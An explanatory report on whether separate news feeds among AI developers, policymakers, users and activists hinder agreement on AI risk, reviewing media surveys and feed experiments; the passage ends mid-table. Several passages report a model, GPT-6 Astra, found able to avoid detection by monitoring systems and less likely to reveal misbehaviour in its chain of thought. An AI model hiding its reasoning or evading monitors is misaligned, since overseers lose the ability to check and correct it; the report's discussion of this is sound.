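# How Separate News Sources Affect Agreement and Negotiation on AI Risk

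## What are separate information feeds, and how could they affect decisions on AI risk?

An information feed is the mix of outlets, accounts, newsletters, meetings and artificial intelligence (AI) assistants from which a person or group learns about a subject. Two groups have separate feeds when their mixes overlap little. The people who decide how to handle the risks of AI do different jobs and may learn about it in different places. These risks include biased decisions, fraud, cyberattacks and, at the extreme, systems that people can no longer control. If the people deciding know different things, they may disagree about how large the risks are, and then about which rules to adopt. They may also disagree for reasons unrelated to their feeds.

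### Four groups and one model release

Developers are the people and companies that build advanced AI models. They choose what to train, how to test it and whether to release it. In September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, held back its model GPT-6.1 Astra, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

Policymakers (legislators, regulators, ministers and diplomats) can make rules that bind every company at once, but their current powers over a new model are limited. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that the US government's pre-release review is voluntary and explicitly does not count as clearance, and that the European Commission can evaluate a model only once it is on the market.

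Users range from a student with a chatbot to a bank with thousands of licences. They can pay, complain, switch or refuse. TechRadar's *GPT-6 is here, but what if we just said 'no thanks'* presented refusal to ordinary readers as an option. One user has little influence, but companies need large numbers of users, and many users also vote.

Activists work mostly by putting pressure on the other three. About 13 students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours in August 2026, and the occupation ended in arrests, according to *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026). A nationwide protest that October called for regulation by Congress and a freeze on rapid AI development, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters*. Activists have not settled among themselves how far they will go. *From hunger strikes to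 human barricades* (Pho, 2026) describes a gap between the urgency of their warnings and their openness to drastic measures.

The groups overlap, since an engineer may also be a subscriber and a protester. Two research communities supply much of the language all four groups use in their arguments. The AI safety community focuses on reliability, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk from AI. Its members ask, for instance, whether people could detect a capable model that was hiding what it was doing. The AI ethics community focuses on fairness, accountability and harms AI already causes. Its members might ask who is responsible when software wrongly turns down a loan applicant.

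OpenAI's release of an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September 2026 illustrates how one event can become different stories for different people. An engineer at another company might read mainly about its speed. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well a model operates a computer, and took about 40 minutes a task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. A British official might read mainly about oversight. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, wrote that the government's testing institute, AISI, had found in Astra "capabilities that could help it avoid detection by monitoring systems", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

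For many paying subscribers, the launch of ChatGPT-6 Astra meant waiting for access. The Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout* reported that OpenAI first gave access to business customers on its cybersecurity platform, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to everyone else. Activists were already responding to Astra before it launched. When OpenAI delayed the model in August, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) quoted Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, as saying that governments should "immediately stop the creation of these superhuman, autonomous AI systems".

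Someone who read only one of these stories could have accurate facts and still have a one-sided picture. But the example shows only that all four were in circulation, not who read which or whether they changed anyone's mind.

### Not hearing other views, and not trusting them

The best-known account of how feeds separate people comes from the American activist and writer Eli Pariser, who introduced the term "filter bubble" in 2011. A filter bubble is a narrowed view of the world produced by software that selects content to suit each user. In an interview with The Marginalian (2011), Pariser called it "the personal universe of information that you live in online". The software tracks what a person and similar people click on, predicts what that person will want next, and shows them more of it. Companies do this because they can sell more advertising when content is relevant.

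People have always preferred some newspapers to others. *Cause for Concern*, an extract from Pariser's book *The Filter Bubble*, argues that personalisation adds three things. First, each person is alone in their bubble, whereas viewers of a golf channel at least share a frame of reference. Second, the bubble is invisible. A friend of Pariser's, who was not a stockbroker, searched for the oil company BP and got results that leaned towards investment news, and she never learned why. Third, people do not choose to enter the bubble, whereas viewers who choose a conservative or liberal channel can allow for its slant.

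Pariser's claim is therefore about individuals and does not easily apply to groups. If software gave every person a unique view, it would separate developers from one another as well as from activists. For developers and activists to drift apart as groups, the members of each must share something the other group lacks, such as colleagues, conferences or newsletters. Groups like these resemble the audience of Pariser's golf channel more than the people in his filter bubbles.

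Separate feeds arise partly from selective exposure, which is people's tendency to choose sources that fit their views or work. An engineer reads technical release notes because the job requires it, and an organiser reads other organisers for the same reason. Both can end up with a narrow feed without an algorithm or any wish to avoid disagreement.

*Modeling the Movement of Beliefs* (2025) notes that researchers have used these terms so loosely that their findings are hard to compare. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen made the most influential attempt to clarify them in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2020), which distinguishes people who do not hear other views from people who have learned to distrust them.

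Nguyen defines an epistemic bubble as a network whose coverage is inadequate because it leaves out relevant sources. Software, selective exposure or accident can cause the omission, so a filter bubble is one kind of epistemic bubble. A network can be a bubble even if every member is intelligent and reliable. Nguyen imagines someone whose whole network consists of professors of aesthetics. This person gets excellent news about opera and ballet but misses the country's slide into fascism.

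Such a network also makes its members too confident. Nguyen borrows an example from Wittgenstein, in which a man looks through several copies of the same newspaper and treats each one as further proof of the headline. Ten colleagues who all learned of a safety test from one post can similarly mistake one piece of evidence for ten.

An echo chamber is a group whose members hear mostly one another and have learned to distrust outsiders. Nguyen's fuller definition has three parts:

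- members assign outsiders some active demerit, such as dishonesty or incompetence;
- they give insiders unusually high trust;
- belonging to the group requires agreement with certain core beliefs, and those beliefs include the reasons for distrust.

In many cases the group also has a way of turning criticism into support, which the philosopher Endre Begby calls evidential preemption. Suppose a circle of activists believes that company researchers play down dangers for money. A researcher then says that some danger is small. The members expected exactly this, so the statement does nothing to reassure them, and whoever predicted it gains credit. A circle of developers could treat its critics the same way, by expecting them to exaggerate for attention. (Both circles are invented for illustration.)

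Nguyen does not think people in echo chambers are stupid. Everyone depends on specialists whose work they cannot check, and echo chambers exploit that dependence. People depend heavily on specialists in AI, where even official testers have only partial access. The Stack reported that during AISI's evaluation of Astra, OpenAI's interface left out up to 80% of the summaries of the model's reasoning on long simulated cyber operations. Readers of AISI's findings have to trust AISI, which has to rely partly on OpenAI.

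The distinction matters because the two problems need different remedies. Showing members of an epistemic bubble what they have missed is enough to break it. Doing the same in an echo chamber may strengthen it, because members see contrary evidence from a discredited source as confirmation of their views. Nguyen thinks they must first come to trust someone outside the chamber. His example is Derek Black, raised by a neo-Nazi father to lead the movement, who began to reconsider after a Jewish fellow student, Matthew Stevenson, kept inviting him to Shabbat dinners. A government that sends activists a technical briefing may therefore solve the problem if they simply had not seen the material, or worsen it if they already regarded the government as a mouthpiece for industry.

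The distinction between bubbles and echo chambers also affects what counts as evidence. Nguyen criticises media researchers who found that liberals and conservatives visit many of the same news sites and concluded that echo chambers do not exist. Visiting the same sites is evidence against bubbles, but someone in an echo chamber may read the other side every day and believe none of it. A study of AI groups would need to measure both what people see and whom they believe. Nguyen offers concepts and cases rather than measurements, and his main real-world case is research by Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella on American conservative media. Black offers a single story, so we can't tell from either source how common echo chambers are among people who work on AI.

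### From different sources to harder agreement

The argument that separate feeds obstruct rules on AI has four steps. Groups that use different sources see different evidence. Different evidence leads them to different beliefs about the risk. Each group then comes to distrust people who seem to be ignoring the obvious, and that distrust makes agreement harder. The argument needs all four steps, so evidence for only one is weak support for the conclusion. If each step hypothetically had a 70% chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that all four held would be about 24%.

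Different sources may carry the same evidence. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) covered Astra's new abilities, its staged release, its cyber risks and the difficulty of monitoring it. *GPT-6 Astra上线首日翻车* (鲍), written in Chinese for a financial site, covered both subscribers' anger and safety advocates' criticism. A regular reader of either source would have seen at least two of the four stories.

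People who see different evidence may not form different beliefs, since they can ignore what they see or hold views too firmly for one more article to change them. Experimenters have altered social media feeds to find out how often beliefs change as a result. Different evidence could at least plausibly lead to different beliefs about AI, because accurate evidence can support either reassurance or concern. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. It also reports that Astra was less likely to reveal misbehaviour in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read. Someone who saw only the first finding would reasonably worry less than someone who saw only the second.

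Disagreement does not have to turn into distrust either. In Nguyen's account, a person who is merely in a bubble has no prior reason to dismiss an outsider. People who already distrust AI companies may also stop reading what the companies publish, in which case their feed is a result of their distrust rather than its cause.

Parties who distrust each other can still agree to a rule if each gains from it and can check that the other complies. Groups with different fears can also want the same rule. For example, a duty to report serious AI incidents would help both people worried about loss of control and people worried about wrongful loan refusals. Shared beliefs do make agreement easier, which is why political scientists such as Peter Haas study epistemic communities, networks of recognised experts who share values, causal beliefs, standards of evidence and a policy aim. But people who hold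 all the same beliefs about a risk can still fail to agree on who should pay to reduce it.

### Interests and values as rival explanations

The groups may disagree because they have different interests, which would remain even if everyone read the same news. A developer earns money from a release, a subscriber wants the product, a minister may want investment, and a campaigning organisation needs supporters.

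Astra's launch gives this explanation some support. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in an essay on the company's blog that no lab had solved alignment (getting a model to act as its makers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. His colleague Micah Carroll argued that it was in everyone's interest to agree on shared limits, to avoid "races to the bottom". The Stack reported both warnings. OpenAI had this information and released the model anyway. Competition of the kind Carroll described is one likely reason. Each lab might prefer that all labs slow down, but not want to slow down alone.

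Another possible reading is that OpenAI's managers looked at the same findings and judged that better alignment and wider monitoring made up for the loss. They had already delayed Astra for safety testing, and later in September they withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, so commercial interest does not determine all their decisions.

Differing values are the other main rival explanation for disagreement. Two people can agree that an AI system has a one in a hundred chance of causing a disaster but disagree about whether that risk is tolerable. AI safety and AI ethics researchers have argued for years about whether catastrophic risk or present discrimination deserves a regulator's time first, and people can disagree about this even when they agree on the facts about both. Values may also shape factual beliefs. Nguyen describes the "cultural cognition" thesis of Dan Kahan and Donald Braman, which holds that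 cultural commitments come before factual beliefs and influence which evidence a person gives weight to. If they are right, people would not all reach the same beliefs even if they were given the same evidence.

If developers and activists read different things and hold different views, any of these explanations could be correct, because interests and values also influence what people choose to read. To tell the explanations apart, researchers need cases where one factor changes and the others stay the same.

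| Source of the gap | If all groups study the same evidence | If a person's stake changes but their reading does not |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Estimates of the risk move closer together | Little changes |
| Learned distrust | The effect depends on who supplies the evidence | Little changes |
| Conflicting interests | Private estimates may converge; public positions stay apart | The position follows the stake |
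| Conflicting values | Estimates may converge; preferred rules stay apart | Little changes |

The second test is hard to run because a researcher who leaves an AI company for a non-profit usually changes colleagues, and so information feeds, at the same time. The first is more practical, but a failure to converge would be ambiguous, because participants might distrust the source or their values might lead them to discount the evidence itself. An experimenter could separate these explanations by attributing the same findings to a company for some participants and to a critic for others. If belief in the findings depends on the name attached, distrust explains at least part of the failure to converge.

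## Where do developers, policymakers, users and activists learn about AI?

In surveys, developers, policymakers and ordinary users share several large platforms, and growing numbers of all three use AI assistants, but the groups differ in which sources they prefer and how much they rely on them. These findings only partly support the claim that the groups use different sources, which is the starting point of the argument that separate feeds obstruct rules on AI. Most of the surveys covered news, politics or software in general, not AI specifically. Several come from firms that sell communications or marketing advice and gain from showing that audiences are hard to reach.

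### Developers and researchers

AI news often breaks on X, formerly Twitter. According to Axios' *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat*, from September 2026, researchers and executives announce and argue about models, papers and job moves there before other outlets report them. In a 2025 post on X, the researcher Andrej Karpathy coined "vibe coding", now a common name for having AI write software from loose instructions. Researchers at Chinese laboratories also use X to reach readers abroad. AI researchers were already an influential group on Twitter when Elon Musk bought it in 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

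OpenAI has since bought TBPN, a live technology show on X that this audience watches. Axios cites a Financial Times report that the price was rumoured to be in the "low hundreds of millions" of dollars. Shows like TBPN do not always draw large audiences, but many of their viewers are AI insiders. OpenAI can therefore influence what some developers hear about it and its rivals, though the purchase alone does not show that it has done so.

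Axios gives no figure for how many AI researchers rely on X. Surveys of developers give figures, but for a much broader group, few of whom are likely to train advanced models. In early 2026, SlashData, a research firm that writes for companies marketing to developers, reached more than 11,500 people in 95 countries for a survey. *Where do developers go to learn, connect, and stay informed* draws on about 3,000 developers from that survey who use social media to find information about software. When asked which platforms they preferred for keeping up to date, 45% chose YouTube and 42% chose X. Habits varied by country, and in Japan 76% chose X.

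X looks much less important in Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025). Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, asked developers which community platforms they wanted to use in the following year. Of the 30,190 who answered, 42.1% chose YouTube, 32.8% Reddit, 20.7% LinkedIn, 9.1% Bluesky (a rival to X) and 8.9% X. Fewer than half of those who already used X wanted to keep using it.

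These results can both be right. SlashData counted only developers who use social media for software information, and it asked about following events. Stack Overflow asked about communities, and a programmer may check X every morning without wanting to spend more time there. Because the surveys produced figures as different as 42% and 8.9%, any figure for how many developers "use X" should be reported with the question that was asked.

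Neither survey singles out people who work on AI. For *The 2025 AI Engineering Report*, Yaron (2025), who works for the investment firm Amplify Partners, asked people who build products with AI which newsletters and podcasts they learned something from at least once a month. Latent Space, which publishes both, ranked first on both lists. This is weak evidence of its popularity, because Latent Space was a partner in the survey and Yaron recruited some of the 500 respondents from people who attended a conference or watched its livestream. The survey does suggest that AI engineers have specialist outlets that few people outside the field are likely to follow.

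Developers also differ among themselves. In State of CSS (2026), a survey of web developers, the second most popular video creator was The Primeagen, whose channel rarely covers CSS, the language that controls how web pages look. The organisers suggested, but did not test, that developers who are sceptical of AI might like the channel's more measured opinions about it. If so, some developers choose sources partly by their attitude to AI, which would be selective exposure within one profession.

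AI assistants are becoming a source too. In a February 2026 survey, Stack Overflow (2026) found that 64% of developers used AI to learn, up from 44% in 2025 and 37% in 2024. Over the same period, the share who used eight or more learning resources fell from about 49% to 7%. Most of that fall came in a single year, so a change in how Stack Overflow asked the question or counted the answers may explain part of it. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* discloses that it designed the February survey with OpenAI, which sells such assistants. It also reports that developers still checked what they learned against traditional online resources.

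A few people with many followers have long picked out research papers for others to read. Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, compared more than 8,000 papers that AI influencers had shared on Twitter between December 2018 and October 2023 with control papers matched on nine characteristics. The median citation count of the shared papers was two to three times that of the controls. A small number of accounts may have steered what a whole field read. The influencers may also have been good at spotting papers that researchers would have cited anyway, since matching on nine characteristics cannot rule out other differences, such as quality.

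Some researchers now use Bluesky for the same purpose. *Paper Skygest* (2026) describes a personalised Bluesky feed that shows users posts about research papers from their own network. One user called it the first feed that felt like "proper academic twitter". Its users chose the feed and know what it filters, unlike the people in Pariser's filter bubbles.

### Policymakers

Some US policymakers now use AI to help form their opinions. In 2026, Penta Group, a consultancy, surveyed 2,060 policymakers and senior staff across Congress, the administration and federal agencies. According to Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers*, 27% said that AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025 and level with experts and web searches. Six in ten used AI at least once a day, and the most common use was background research on policies and issues. Republicans were more likely than Democrats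 to use it daily (69% against 57%) and less likely to avoid it in their daily work (5% against 13%).

*Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*, a Washington Post article, draws on interviews with more than two dozen lawmakers and staffers about how they use chatbots. Senator Tommy Tuberville asks ChatGPT about Medicare and Medicaid on long drives across Alabama. A Republican aide described a subcommittee that had used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and to help write the questions, so a chatbot may have influenced which experts the legislators heard.

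Chatbot makers also limit what their products will say. The House of Representatives bought 6,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot, which declines to criticise parties or politicians. That limit is easy to notice because users can see when Copilot refuses. Staff would find it harder to notice if a chatbot played down a risk that its maker preferred not to discuss. The Washington Post reported no example of this, but Congress may regulate the companies that build the chatbots.

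Policymakers do not necessarily trust the sources they use. DCI, a public affairs firm, and Victory Phones, a polling company, surveyed 400 influential people in Washington, including policymakers, political professionals, advocates and issue experts. Beecher Local's *Washington insiders* (2026) reported that 75% regularly used social media, but only 9% trusted it most. Although 67% of Washington organisations used AI tools, 4% of respondents had high confidence in the accuracy of AI-generated news and policy information. These results illustrate Nguyen's distinction between hearing a source and trusting it.

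Democrats and Republicans in Washington also get their news from different sources. Avoq (2026), a communications and lobbying firm, found that Democratic insiders read news sites heavily, while Republicans read newsletters significantly more than other news sources. Avoq counted insiders from Donald Trump's MAGA movement separately, and they favoured X and search engines. The most followed commentator was Ezra Klein among Democrats, Jake Sherman among Republicans and Elon Musk among MAGA insiders.

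LinkedIn was the main exception. About half of all insiders checked it, and all three political groups used it to discuss policy. A year earlier, Avoq's *LinkedIn emerges as the only shared platform* (2025) reported that it was the most widely used and most trusted platform in every group. Avoq sells advice on tailoring messages to these audiences, and its announcements give no sample sizes, so the direction of the differences is more believable than their size.

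Policymakers therefore belong to different audiences. A MAGA adviser who spends time on X may see more posts by AI researchers than a Democratic adviser who reads news sites. But if the MAGA adviser follows only political accounts, they may see none.

The *EU Media Poll 2023* (2023), a Brussels poll from the public relations firm Burson, ranked Politico as the most influential source on the EU, narrowly ahead of The Economist, with the Financial Times third. LinkedIn was the second most used social channel after WhatsApp, and use of X had declined. These results are now three years old.

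A 2026 study by the Council of the EU found that nearly all the Brussels correspondents it surveyed, who write for this audience, used WhatsApp and Signal to communicate and find sources. They also relied heavily on the social media accounts of politicians, officials, academics and experts. The important platforms were X, LinkedIn and Bluesky. An official who never opens X may therefore still read what an AI researcher posted there if a journalist reports it. Private messages are much harder for outsiders to study, so surveys of public platforms may miss some of the most influential exchanges.

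Researchers ran AI detectors on motions in the UK Parliament and concluded that MPs' use of AI had quadrupled in four years, according to Holyrood's *AI use is on the up by MPs* (2026). None of the MPs involved had disclosed using AI. Detectors make mistakes, and an MP who drafts a motion with AI has not necessarily learned anything from it, so this is weaker evidence about policymakers' information sources than Penta's survey.

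### Users

The Reuters Institute (2026), a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford, found in its latest Digital News Report that social media and video networks have overtaken television and news organisations' own sites and apps as the most common way to get news. The report is based on a YouGov survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. EMARKETER's *Social platforms overtake news sites, redefining digital media reach* puts social and video networks at 54% and news organisations' sites and apps at 51%.

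Chatbots are still a minor source of news. In the same survey, 10% of people used them for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and only 1% called them their main source, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). Use was highest among people extremely interested in news, at 19%, compared with 7% among those with little interest. It was also above average on the far left and far right. Of the people who used chatbots for news, 44% trusted the news chatbots provide, compared with 17% of those who did not.

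People who get news from a chatbot may never see who reported it. Across 27 markets, 9% of respondents used chatbots for news. Roughly four in ten of those users, or 4% of all respondents, said they always or often clicked through to the original source, compared with 19% of all respondents for search engines. The Reuters Institute warns that people may misremember or overstate how often they click.

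American figures are close to the global ones. Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* reports that, of 5,153 US adults surveyed in August 2025, 9% got news from chatbots often or sometimes and 75% never did. According to Pew, only 24% of those who got news this way found it easy to tell what was true. For a breaking story, 36% of Americans turned first to a preferred news organisation, 28% to a search engine, 19% to social media and 1% to a chatbot, according to Pew figures in Mediaite's *New Poll Suggests Americans Are Shunning AI as a Breaking News Source*.

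At least some policymakers rely on newsletters more than the public does. Three in ten US adults get news from newsletters at least sometimes, and most of those people don't read most of the newsletters they get, according to Pew Research Center's *Email Newsletters as a Source of News* (2026). Republican insiders in Washington read newsletters more than any other news source. If only a policy newsletter reported on an AI model, the report could reach many congressional offices but very few voters.

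Users' news sources also differ by age. Television is still the main source of information for EU citizens overall, at 71%, but 65% of those aged 15 to 24 turn mainly to social media for political and social affairs, according to ERYICA's *European Parliament Social Media Survey* (2025). LSE's *How AI is shaping elections* (2026) reports that a survey of more than 2,000 adults in Britain by Sayeh Yousefi, Ben Tappin and Jens Koed Madsen found that more people were using AI for political information.

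All of these surveys cover the general public, including people who never use AI, and ask about news of every kind. They also don't measure what people learn about AI outside the news. A student may lose faith in a chatbot after it invents a reference, and a bank employee may learn about AI's risks from a compliance course.

### Activists

Evidence on activists is less direct. Fortune (2026) reported in July that some American progressives are turning from established media to alternatives. Reece Peck, a professor of media culture at the College of Staten Island, said that left-wing alternative media had grown slowly since Bernie Sanders' 2016 presidential campaign. Shows such as "The Young Turks" and "Chapo Trap House" gained attention then but did not reach most Democratic voters. According to the article, the potential audience is larger now because Democrats have seen that faith in institutions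 did not prevent Trump's return.

If AI activists follow the same path, many will hear about AI from commentators who distrust both companies and government. But the article is not about AI, and AI activists do not belong to a single political movement. Someone fighting a data centre (a building full of the computers that run AI) may learn most from neighbours and planning meetings. A trade unionist may learn from colleagues whose jobs are changing, and a campaigner worried about losing control of AI may read the same X threads as engineers. These are plausible guesses, as the surveys of developers, officials and the public did not measure these habits.

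Professional campaigners' news sources may be more like those of officials than those of protesters. A lobbyist for an AI safety charity could well read the same newsletters as the congressional staff they meet, and have a quite different feed from the students who occupied OpenAI's office. DCI and Victory Phones included policy advocates in their Washington sample, but Beecher Local reported the results for advocates and policymakers together, so its report doesn't show whether the two groups differ.

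### How far the feeds overlap

Several sources reach more than one group. The percentages below come from different questions, so a higher number in a row does not mean heavier use.

| Source | Developers | Policymakers | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | SlashData: 42% prefer it for keeping up to date | Avoq: a favourite of MAGA insiders | Axios: 125 million people use the mobile app daily |
| LinkedIn | SlashData: 44% prefer it for engaging with peers | Avoq: about half of Washington insiders check it | No figure |
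| YouTube | SlashData: 45% prefer it for keeping up to date | No figure | EMARKETER: 34% watch news video there weekly |
| AI assistants | Stack Overflow: 64% use AI to learn | Axios: 27% say AI informs their perspective | Reuters Institute: 10% use chatbots for news weekly |

Figures for platform use tend to overstate how much the groups' feeds overlap, because people on the same platform can see different information. An engineer and a legislator can both check LinkedIn every day without seeing one post in common, and two people can ask the same chatbot different questions about the same model.

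Surveys of which platforms people use can also understate how much news they share, because stories travel between platforms. Axios reported that an Anthropic researcher's resignation thread on X in September 2026 drew more than 100 million views and led to widespread news coverage. Someone who doesn't use X could have learned of it from television that evening, but a platform survey would still record that person and an AI engineer who uses X as having separate feeds.

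None of these surveys asked developers, policymakers, users and activists the same questions, so they cannot show which group is the most isolated, or whether developers' feeds differ more from activists' than Democratic insiders' feeds do from MAGA insiders'. Suitable questions already exist in Devographics' *State of AI 2025* (2025), which asked developers which newsletters, podcasts, video creators and people they followed to learn about AI. Researchers could ask legislative staff, chatbot subscribers and members of campaign groups the same questions, and then check which AI stories each named source had carried.

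## Do personalised feeds change what people believe?

Experiments that alter people's feeds reliably change what they see, but only sometimes change their opinions. The shifts in opinion have been small and have concerned current issues more than party loyalty. Nearly all of this evidence is about party politics, mostly American, so it applies to AI risk only by analogy.

### Why studies of echo chambers disagree

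In *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research*, Hartmann, Wang and colleagues (2024) reviewed 129 peer-reviewed studies of social media from before 2024. They classified 76 as supporting the idea that echo chambers exist, 27 as having mixed results and 26 as giving it little or no support. These counts can't settle whether echo chambers exist, because the studies measured different things. Journals may also be more likely to publish studies that find echo chambers than studies that don't.

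Most of the support comes from studies of network ties. Researchers typically collect likes, follows or reposts from one platform and use software to find clusters of users who interact more with one another than with everyone else. Then they estimate each user's politics, for instance from the news sites the user links to, and check whether the members of a cluster lean the same way. Members often do, because people tend to connect with others like themselves, a tendency called homophily.

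Surveys tend not to find echo chambers. Most of the 20 surveys in the review covered a person's whole media diet, including television and newspapers. Someone who reposts only fellow Democrats on X may watch the same evening news as their Republican neighbours, which repost data would not show. The two methods can therefore give different results for the same person and both be accurate.

Even on one platform, the result can depend on which connections researchers measure. One team studying Catalan parliamentarians on Twitter found separate camps in the network of their relations but not in their retweet network.

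Each method also has errors that favour its usual result. Platform data over-represent the most active and most partisan users. Survey respondents may exaggerate how varied their reading is, or forget what they saw. Some network studies are close to circular, because researchers infer people's politics from their connections and then use those politics to explain the connections.

The 76 supportive studies are limited as evidence about beliefs for two further reasons. First, hardly any of the 129 studies measured learned distrust of outsiders, which defines an echo chamber in Nguyen's sense, so most of the support is for clustering. Second, disagreement may cause the clustering. Hartmann and colleagues found more support for echo chambers in studies from the United States and Britain than in studies from Germany, France and the Netherlands, and suggest that divided societies may produce divided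 networks. Most studies that linked echo chambers to polarisation were correlational, so they cannot show which came first. Experiments can show this because the researcher decides who gets which feed.

### Meta's 2020 election experiment

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment run with Meta on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US presidential election. The researchers recruited American users through invitations at the top of their feeds. For three months, some users kept the usual algorithmic feed, and others got a chronological feed that put the newest posts first.

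On Facebook, the new feed contained 43% less uncivil content, 15.2% more political content and 68.8% more content from untrustworthy sources, according to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023). People also used the platforms less. Yet the researchers found no significant change in political knowledge, in how far apart people stood on issues, or in hostility towards the other party (affective polarisation).

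However, a chronological feed does not reverse a filter bubble. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that it cut the share of Facebook content from like-minded sources from 53.7% to 48.1%, but also cut the share from the other side from 20.7% to 18.7%. A companion experiment by Brendan Nyhan and others tested Pariser's worry more directly. It reduced what people saw from like-minded sources by about a third for three months, and none of its eight measures of political attitudes changed detectably. Much of the replacement content was neither like-minded nor opposed, so people still did not see much more from the other side.

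Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the academic side of the project, suggested several reasons for the null results. Three months may have been too short, the platforms had already existed for many years, and people had other sources. Meta's involvement is another reason to treat the results with caution. The academics had the final say over what they published, but Michael Wagner, whom the project appointed to observe it, concluded that Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected their independence, though he called the studies rigorous.

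### Slanted recommendations for an afternoon

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built their own imitation of YouTube so that they would not depend on a platform. They ran four experiments with 8,883 people. In the first three, participants answered questions about gun control or the minimum wage, then returned about a week later and watched an opening video. After each video, the site offered four more to choose from, taken from YouTube's real recommendations, until participants had watched up to five. Some participants were shown three suggestions that took the same side as the video they had just seen, while the rest were shown two. People spent an average of 23 minutes on the site.

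The slanted menu changed what people watched but barely changed their opinions. Liberals' choices became 6 percentage points more liberal, and conservatives' choices became 12 points less liberal. On an opinion scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), the experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04, and nearly all the estimates were indistinguishable from zero. The exceptions were in the third experiment, where the slanted menu moved conservatives 0.03 to the right and moved moderates who had started with a conservative video by 0.05.

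The fourth experiment addressed a different concern, that recommendations lead people to increasingly extreme material. Liu and colleagues did not let participants choose their videos, and showed some of them a sequence that grew steadily more extreme. This had no substantial effect on opinions either.

The videos could still persuade moderates, whose opinions differed depending on whether the opening video was liberal or conservative. The estimated effects were two to three times the smallest shift that the researchers could have reliably detected from changing the menu. Getting three suggestions out of four from one side, instead of two, probably changed people's viewing too little to move their opinions within half an hour.

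Liu and colleagues say they cannot rule out effects over months, effects on a small and susceptible minority, or larger effects on less prominent issues, where opinions may be easier to change.

For *Putting ‘filter bubble’ effects to the test*, Ludwig, Müller and colleagues (2025) ran working news recommenders with 1,786 people in Germany and 1,306 in the United States. In both countries, a recommender that favoured users' own politics made moderates' opinions more polarised, though it did not make them more hostile to the other side. In Germany, a balanced recommender reduced hostility among moderates but increased it among people with extreme views. Moderates' opinions also shifted in Liu and colleagues' experiments, so people without settled views may be the ones a slanted feed can influence.

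### Hostile posts on X

The experiments on Facebook and Instagram changed several things at once. The chronological feed was less uncivil but more political and less trustworthy, and their effects may have cancelled out. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) varied only exposure to the most hostile political posts.

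For a ten-day experiment, 1,256 American X users recruited during the 2024 election campaign installed a browser extension. Each time a participant opened the algorithmic feed, a language model scored the political posts for eight signs of hostility to democracy or to the other party, such as support for undemocratic practices. A post with at least four counted as hostile. The extension changed nothing for the first three days. Over the next seven, it pushed hostile posts far down the feeds of one group and added extra ones to the feeds of another. Each group had its own control group with unaltered feeds.

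Participants who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 points warmer towards supporters of the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who saw more ended up 2.48 points colder. Both estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the first runs from 0.15 to 4.06 points, so the true effect could be almost nothing or nearly twice the estimate. Piccardi and colleagues calculate that shifts of this size match about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties, but they took the final measurement the day after the experiment, so we don't know how long the effect lasts. The changes in anger and sadness that participants reported while scrolling had disappeared by then.

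About three-quarters of participants said they noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

The outcome here was a feeling about people, not a belief about facts or policy, so it is better evidence on whether feeds produce distrust than on whether they produce different estimates of a risk. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* reports that ordinary ranking may have a similar effect. Users reported how they felt after each post, and posts picked by an engagement-based algorithm left them with a worse view of their political opponents than posts from a chronological feed.

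The results of Piccardi and colleagues do not contradict the earlier Meta-funded work as directly as Science Media Centre Spain suggested, because removing hostile posts is a different intervention from removing an algorithm.

### Switching an algorithm on and switching it off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) offers a more specific way to reconcile the evidence. In 2023, X let users choose between a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed and an algorithmic feed, which reordered those posts and added others. Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed and 24% used the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the feeds and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. 4,965 American users completed the study.

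Some users therefore switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one, and others switched from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one. The table compares each group with people who started on the same feed and stayed there. None of the changes after switching to the chronological feed is statistically significant.

| Share of users who... | Change after switching on | Change after switching off |
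|---|---|---|
| Share Republican policy priorities | +4.7 points | +0.9 points |
| Call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 point |
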